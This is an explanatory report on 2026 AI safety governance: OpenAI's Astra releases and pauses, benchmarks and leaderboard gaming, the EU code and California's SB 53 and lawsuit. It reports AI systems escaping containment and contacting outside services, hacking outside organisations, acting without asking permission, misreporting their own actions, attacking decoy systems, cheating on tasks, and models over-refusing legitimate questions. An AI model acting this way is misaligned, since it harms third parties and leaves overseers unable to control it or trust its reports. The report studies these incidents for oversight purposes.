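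OpenAI could reasonably argue that those rules were the missing standard and that it needed to halt only the work that fell short of them. But it wrote the rules after it knew what Astra could do, and it also judged whether Astra met them. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the rules with.

OpenAI said the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that only wanted to appear careful would probably have chosen something less burdensome. But OpenAI also had to repair security weaknesses that could have exposed it to further attacks, so accepting much of the burden was in its own interest.

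### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating.

OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The Critical rating therefore restricted access to those abilities for longer than it delayed sales of the model.

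This kind of release reduces the conflict between safety and speed, because a company can start earning money from the ordinary version while it works on the dangerous part. It also makes safety depend much more on the safeguards that separate the two, because ordinary customers have access to a Critical model if those safeguards fail.

OpenAI did more testing in those weeks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers to an existing hacking benchmark, so it built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in software that runs code in web browsers. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

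OpenAI based another test on the July attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the agents had been taking and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its best-aligned model so far.

The AI Security Institute, an outside assessor, got a less favourable result on a related question. In simulations, it found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a target's software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Since this result concerns only supplier attacks, the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much a company's conclusion can depend on which tests it chooses to run.

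### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got round the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models until it had more precautions in place.

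The incident was an early test of the monitoring rules OpenAI published in August. Under those rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. If this alert counted as serious, the system detected the problem in time, but staff stopped it about two hours too late. Outsiders could notice the delay because OpenAI had published the time limit.

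A model escaped its controls on 20 September 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task when it should have asked permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a choice between that persistence and having the model stay within its instructions.

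This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer finishing a test, disliking the result and giving up a planned product. The decision does not seem to have come from one of the framework's capability thresholds, since those measure what a model can do and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. Neither Jain's published remarks nor the press reports mention a threshold. The framework may still have played some part, because it lists obedience to instructions among the possible safeguards for a dangerous model.

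Outside pressure could also have contributed. The decision followed two publicised escapes and came 16 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a call OpenAI's chief executive supported. But the specific faults Jain described are enough to explain the decision.

It also helped that OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. In April 2024, company leaders had similarly planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o if its tests went badly. A developer gives up less by withholding an improvement when it already has a strong model on the market.

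### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then its models had gone out of bounds in several tests, so those incidents are the most likely cause. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic did not publicly attribute the pause to a threshold in its framework. The halt reduced external cyber testing while it lasted, so a safety pause does not always mean longer safety testing.

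Less is known about Meta's decision to hold back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited it in mid-September when he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He apparently took it as a sign that companies could make such decisions separately. The example supports the claim that competition doesn't rule out a delay, but it doesn't show how often companies should have delayed a model and failed to.

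Anthropic's six-week delay in November is hard to attribute to its framework. The first promise in the framework's table applies only if no competitor is close, but according to Amodei, American developers are rarely far apart. The second applies only if every serious competitor has contained the risk, which few people would have claimed after that summer. But Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

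The company therefore seems to have done voluntarily in November what it had declined to promise in February. This makes the loss of the pledge look less important, at least for a pause of a few weeks. But a rival can't rely on a decision that depends on one chief executive's judgement, so such a decision reassures it less than a firm commitment would.

### OpenAI's rules by November

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work. By then, OpenAI had an established way to release a Critical model, so the threshold that had interrupted development in August now mainly determined who could become a customer.

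OpenAI described its new procedures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

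OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". No other statement from a frontier developer in 2026 links its own rules so directly to a slower schedule. But OpenAI did not say how many days the requirements added, or how much of that time went to tests and how much to repairs. It also dated the changes from the July incident, so the attack seems to have led to the rules, which then slowed the releases.

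OpenAI had a voluntary safety framework throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet before July its monitoring did not cover every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. The framework gave OpenAI a process for responding to dangers it had noticed, but was less effective at making the company look for this one in advance.

### Whether anyone waited

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical and two days before Astra's release. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic reserved a more powerful version, Mythos 5.1, for selected organisations. Both companies therefore sold one version widely and restricted another.

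Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The launch can't have been a response to the escape on 20 September, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon at first.

None of these releases appears to have waited for a rival's safety work. Companies plan launches well ahead, though, and outsiders can't see a launch that a company quietly postponed. The dates also don't show that anyone hurried to exploit OpenAI's pauses. To find out whether anyone did, researchers would need the release dates companies had planned before 7 August and any changes they made afterward.

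The episode is also a partial test of Anthropic's argument that a company can't safely pause alone. OpenAI slowed down for several weeks while its main rival prepared a new model, and it still launched Astra within two days of that rival. It did not invoke its marginal-risk clause in its August posts or in *Path to Astra*. So a developer can pause for a few weeks without falling far behind, at least if it is one of the leading developers and has other models to sell. A six-month pause might have a different result, but none of the delays announced in 2026 was that long.

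Rivals could avoid the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes this risky. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court found that the competitors' only purpose was to restrict output, the agreement would be illegal whatever its safety benefits. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

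The wording and form of an agreement would therefore matter. The firm contrasts two promises that a court would view very differently: one to slow down collectively, and one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is legally safer, but it leaves out the collective slowdown that would protect testing time. Without an agreement, each company can still publish how it will respond if its rivals behave well or badly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. Those clauses would do more to slow a race if each company could verify what the others were testing.

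## Shared benchmarks and common tests

Frontier developers can't easily check how carefully a rival tests its models, but anyone with access to two models can run the same test on both. A shared benchmark could therefore reduce the pressure to cut testing. If buyers compare scores and choose the safer model, a developer that skimps on safety work loses sales to more careful rivals.

A benchmark can also make testing worse. Suppose a safety team has ten days before a launch and plans to spend three on a well-known benchmark and seven looking for faults nobody has thought of yet. A better score attracts customers, while the open-ended search may produce only bad news, so the company has a reason to move days from the search to the benchmark, or to launch as soon as the model passes.

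### A grade for buyers

MLCommons, an industry-backed non-profit that grew out of a project to benchmark computing speed, released its AILuminate safety benchmark in 2024. Rebecca Weiss, the executive director of MLCommons, said that companies adopting AI had "no common, trusted means of comparing model risk", according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*.

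*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which testers send a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Several AI models together judge each answer, and people check a small sample. The score is the percentage of unsafe answers. The threshold for the top grade is fixed, while the others depend on the scores of the best small, openly available models. The table shows the thresholds for an invented case in which those reference models gave unsafe answers to 2% of prompts.

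| Grade | Unsafe answers compared with the reference | With a reference of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed at 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times as many | From 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 6% or more |

This scale encourages developers to keep making their chatbots safer. If the reference models' rate of unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stayed at 1% would drop from Very Good to Good.

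MLCommons chooses which systems to test and publishes the results on its website. It began with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, and companies that sponsored the work could have their own models included. A company that advertises a grade must name the version of the benchmark, and the product it sells must have the same safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. These rules control how companies use a grade, but they don't set how long before release companies must earn one.

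MLCommons wants the overall grade to help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" But the benchmark does not cover expert attackers, who would get substantially more unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used software to refine its prompts against a model, and its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model could therefore do well on fixed prompts and still give unsafe answers to a persistent attacker, so a good grade alone is not enough to justify a release.

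MLCommons has been fairly open about such weaknesses. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind an earlier version of its benchmark listed flaws that could create a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0. Some of the benchmark's authors work for Google and Meta, whose models it grades, so the project has relevant expertise but also a possible conflict of interest.

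### One prompt or a whole conversation

AILuminate version 1.0 tests one prompt and one answer at a time. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that such tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole can reveal preparations for a romance scam.

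Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the answers of the model under test, which fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This can be much stricter than testing with single prompts. If a model had a 2% chance of going wrong in each reply, and the replies were independent, it would fail 2% of single-prompt tests but 33% of conversations with 20 replies. Each conversation also requires 20 times as many replies, so a developer that adopted this method would have to do more testing or cover fewer topics.

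The paper also criticises tests that count only refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test, although a suicidal person may need sympathy and directions to human help. A company in a hurry could raise its score by making its model refuse more often. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

### Public scoreboards

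In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of finding a reusable way past each model's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that these costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI could give only a minimum cost for two of the models because its search never succeeded against them.

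Cost has no maximum, so this measure can keep rewarding developers for stronger safeguards even after they overtake their rivals. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard, which gives the weakest developers a target, but a developer that already meets it gains nothing from testing further.

Gray Swan (2026) launched a broader comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks include one for cheating on tasks, where Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

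Different tests have different winners, so a developer can advertise the test that favors it. Buyers need to know which risk matters for their use. For instance, a customer that lets an AI agent read incoming email should care a great deal about prompt injection.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers and created 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did poorly, which is some evidence that this relationship did not skew the results in the company's favor.

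Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That would require customers to act on the scores, and the tracker is too new to show whether they do. Public scores also tend to be published after a model's release, so they are more likely to affect how a developer tests its next model.

### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena shows that developers can manipulate a benchmark when its score becomes commercially important. On this public leaderboard, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. It measures preference rather than safety, but developers could also manipulate a safety benchmark.

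*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there in one month before releasing Llama 4. The Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions without requiring them to publish every result.

Publishing only the best result inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. If the scores of 27 variants differed only by chance, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' true level. If each version of an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance of at least one pass in 27 independent attempts would be 94%.

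Testing many versions can help a developer find a safer one, but hiding the failures is a problem. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

Developers can also train for the test. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in its rules. They disclosed this, and their proposed limits would apply to Cohere too.

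### Secret questions

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes it harder to train models for the test. AILuminate has a hidden set of prompts as well as a practice set. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, also withheld the questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with the US government's AI standards centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely shared tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This means they learn to do well on familiar questions without becoming equally good at new ones.

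DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, which a test of whether models can recognise danger would have missed.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market, because nobody can rerun the real one with different benchmark rules. The simulated market has six AI developers, a benchmark organisation, a regulator, four kinds of funder, news media and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their training budgets between research, safety and product work. In some runs all decisions follow fixed rules, while in others language models play the developers, funders and regulator.

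The main experiment tested the effect of keeping benchmarks secret. The researchers ran each condition 50 times with fixed rules and 10 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making decisions. In the Sonnet runs, switching from public to secret benchmarks brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of the 13 and moved them further from it on the other three.

For the medical benchmark, one of the three, the researchers assumed that secret questions would test a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. The secret questions gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers were strong, and less for knowledge, where they were weaker. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to customers. Even when secrecy prevents memorisation, scores can therefore be misleading if the questions measure the wrong thing.

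A much smaller experiment tested a benchmark organisation that takes money from developers. Developers that paid got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored, and all developers could buy extra attempts at the leaderboard. The average share of developers' budgets spent on safety fell by 0.9 percentage points in one pair of Sonnet runs and by 1.2 in the other. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while reducing its safety share by about two.

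These results are weak evidence that selling early access reduces safety spending. Two pairs of runs are too few to rule out chance, and the choice of language model made a bigger difference. In the secrecy experiment, developers spent about 26% to 30% of their budgets on safety when Sonnet made the decisions, but only 20% to 24% with Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller experiment also introduced early access, extra attempts and new sources of money at the same time, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

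The simulation is even less informative about testing time, because it represents safety spending as a share of the training budget and leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide whether to release a model. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers can also test a rival's models for comparison. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Both published their findings that August.

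Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. These refusals helped the models avoid false answers but made them less useful.

An exercise like this can make testing more thorough because each company brings tests the other did not design. A rival also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, although it may be tempted to choose tests on which its own models do well. But these models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have lengthened testing before their release. To lengthen pre-release testing, the companies would have to share unreleased models, which would reveal their plans to each other.

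### Reporting biological and chemical tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* standardises how developers report tests rather than the tests themselves. A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test, but readers would then have the information to criticise the test.

STREAM's sample text on timing describes a team that finishes its tests on 23 December and discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, before the model's release on 25 January. That leaves 33 days between the last test and the release, far more than the week or so that outside testers have often had for their entire evaluation. But STREAM does not set a minimum, and a developer that allowed two days could satisfy the criterion by reporting it.

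Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Some of its criteria are alternatives to one another, which leaves 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, and seven were satisfied by none. For example, no report gave a sample question or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

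One case from the study shows how an easy benchmark can hide a change in a model's abilities. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a virology test that required one correct answer to each question. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. The test's creators later used a harder version that required all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but not how that choice might affect the result.

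All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't show what the standard achieved. Researchers could score the same companies' later reports to see whether reporting became more complete, though more complete reports would not necessarily mean longer tests.

### The US government's hacking tests

A government can give rival developers a common test before they release their models. Stanciuc reports that President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities on 2 June 2026, and that officials completed it by their deadline. In early August, they were still discussing the next steps.

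The framework's effect on release schedules will depend on which developers take part and when they submit their models. If every major developer had to submit a model a fixed number of days before release, none could gain an advantage by giving the testers less time. If each developer can choose the date, the government may get only the few days that other outside testers have had. A developer that doesn't take part can avoid the wait.

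Publishing detailed test results would let buyers compare models but could also help criminals choose one. The government could instead publish a grade and the dates of the test, which would reveal a rushed evaluation, and keep the details of successful attacks secret.

### Evidence of longer or deeper testing

There is no good evidence that any of these benchmarks has led a developer to test longer. Public scores and standard reports are becoming more common, but they don't show whether a company delayed a launch to improve its score.

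There is slightly better evidence that shared benchmarks lead to deeper testing. OpenAI did extra work to replace a hacking benchmark because Astra might have seen the answers. But OpenAI was already investigating whether Astra had crossed a threshold in its safety framework, so a shared benchmark was not the main cause of the extra work.

The evidence that benchmarks narrow testing is also indirect. Meta's 27 variants show how far a company may go to improve a public score, and the virology test shows how a simple measure can miss a change. Neither example shows that a safety team gave up an open-ended search to spend more time on a benchmark.

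Developers could check whether a new benchmark narrows their testing or adds to it by comparing the hours their staff spent on different risks before and after it appeared. If the benchmark covered prompt injection but not biological weapons, for example, a shift in hours from biological weapons to prompt injection would suggest that testing had narrowed. If hours on prompt injection increased and hours on other risks stayed the same, the benchmark would probably have added to testing.

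## Voluntary codes backed by law in the EU and California

A developer that ignores a shared benchmark loses nothing unless its customers object. The European Union and California have both given safety promises legal consequences while leaving companies some choice about what they promise. In the EU, a company can follow a voluntary code to show that it complies with a mandatory law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, lets them decide most of its contents, and can penalise them for not following it.

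### Signing the EU code, or refusing to

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act leaves open what counts as an adequate evaluation, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, fills in much of the detail.

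*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

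Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hasn't signed must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code.

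A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its legal duties stay the same. It must still prove that it manages the risks of its models, though it can choose how. A company that abandons an ordinary pledge, such as the White House commitments, is left with no such duty.

The code gives companies less protection than the presumption of conformity that device makers get from a harmonised standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Unlike aircraft, AI models also don't need a regulator's approval before release in the EU, so a developer that skimps on tests can start selling its model and deal with the Commission later.

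### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* adds that the EU can bar a company from the EU market.

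Whether a fine of 3% of annual turnover would protect testing depends on how much a delay costs. Suppose that giving outside assessors four weeks instead of one delays a release by three weeks, and that the new model would raise the company's annual turnover by 10%. The delay then costs about 0.6% of a year's turnover (10% × 3/52), and the maximum fine outweighs this if the company sees at least a 19% chance of having to pay it. If the model would raise turnover by 50%, the chance would have to be about 96%.

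These invented figures leave out customers the company might permanently lose to a rival, which would raise the cost of the delay, and exclusion from the EU market, which would raise the cost of the breach.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has begun by requesting information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Some of them covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August had been very cooperative. He saw that supervision first-hand, but his clients' interests may influence his account.

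*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped during tests and hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers such models, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. The code commits signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release, so it may cover more than the Act does. If so, a signatory that broke the commitment on development might face no legal sanction.

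By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. He also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Large fines deter a company less if it expects nobody to verify its declarations.

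### Twenty business days

The code's safety chapter commits signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Its example is that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. The commitment covers a company's own evaluators and, under a separate provision, outside assessors.

The 20-day figure is a guideline. Signatories commit to providing appropriate time, which depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, so they could defend a shorter period for a routine test of a familiar risk. Charnock and colleagues overstate the commitment when they write at one point that the code "requires" 20 days. But if the Commission investigates, a developer that allowed one week would have to explain why a quarter of the suggested time was enough.

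The code is firmer about paperwork, setting two deadlines as requirements rather than examples. A signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

Some of the 20 days can also fall before the model is finished, because the period includes time for designing tests, and assessors can do some of that work before they receive the final version. A developer could therefore follow the guideline and still give assessors only a few days with the model that customers will use.

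Signatories can rely on their own tests if they search early for qualified outside assessors, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and find none. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A company can also skip outside assessment if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and there must be no other reason to expect more danger. The reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Companies make this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might need outside tests for hacking but not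 for biological weapons.

The code partly addresses the objection from Charnock and colleagues that a model may change during those 20 days. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before release, but they needn't repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Assessors who began with an early version could therefore rerun only the tests whose results might have changed. But someone has to decide which tests to rerun, and a developer close to its launch date has a reason to keep the number small.

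Twenty business days is also a long time in this market. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities, and the median model to top that index stays there for seven weeks. A company that delayed its release by four weeks while its rivals kept to their schedules would cut a seven-week lead to three, but the lead would stay at seven weeks if every company took the same four weeks. A company would therefore lose much less by following the guideline if its rivals followed it too, but the words "for example" allow each of them not to.

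### Whether signatories gave testers longer

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the longest continuous access that any outside tester had to a model before its release. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. These periods are longer than the single week often reported elsewhere, partly because they describe the tester who got the most time. The figures come mainly from the companies, and neither Google nor xAI named its testers.

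The code probably did not cause the two longest periods, because customers could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 when the final text was published on 10 July 2025, although the companies may have known what was in the drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, but the periods reported for three models they released later that year (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) were all shorter than 20 business days.

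This is weak evidence that the code failed, because it comes from months when the AI Office could not yet fine anyone and had promised to treat companies as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out all their commitments. Models released since August 2026 would provide a better test, but published evaluations of them generally omit the dates of access. The AI Office could ask for those dates and publish the median testing window for each year without naming any company. If the median moved towards 20 business days after August 2026, that would be good evidence that enforcement had made a difference.

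### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and responds to serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

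A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. This deadline addresses a weakness of the White House and Seoul commitments, which let companies publish safety results weeks after a launch. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

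SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, though it sets no minimum testing time and doesn't require outside tests. If a company promised in its framework to give outside assessors four weeks with every new model, giving them one week would break the law. The Attorney General could then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

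For a company just large enough to fall under these rules, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A company can also change its framework before a rushed launch without the state's approval, though it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Vague wording makes enforcement even harder. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law because it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods.

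From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and what his office considers similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page, both older and more general than SB 53. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other deals with public nuisances.

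California alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state claims that OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. On this theory, the assurances were misleading, and the state can act against them as it would against any other misleading claim by a business. It generally has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company intended to deceive.

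In its nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on a promise, California argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful hacking agents without adequate containment. It wants the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to remove the danger. The order could have more effect than the penalties if it specified how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests.

No court has tested these claims, including the state's claims that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

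OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly. These statements predate the lawsuit and don't address the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading. OpenAI and California differ most clearly on how predictable the attack was, with OpenAI describing a new kind of danger and California considering the attack "entirely foreseeable".

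Bonta blames a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety, but his main complaint is about how OpenAI contained its tests, not how long they lasted. Longer tests in the same environment might have given the agents more chances to escape. A win for California could still slow development if OpenAI had to secure each test environment before using it.

### The incentive to promise less

A careful lawyer may advise a company not to make a promise that the state can enforce. Suppose a developer usually gives outside assessors four weeks to test a model but expects one release in ten to be urgent. If it promised four weeks for every model, it could be penalized for shortening the urgent test. Promising "appropriate" time instead would carry very little risk of a penalty, but would also let the developer shorten the other nine tests.

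SB 53 is more vulnerable to this problem than the EU code because each company writes the document that the state enforces. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it replaced that policy's pledge to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, so the timing isn't evidence that SB 53 caused it. But the two documents show how a company can keep its legal obligations separate from its more ambitious goals.

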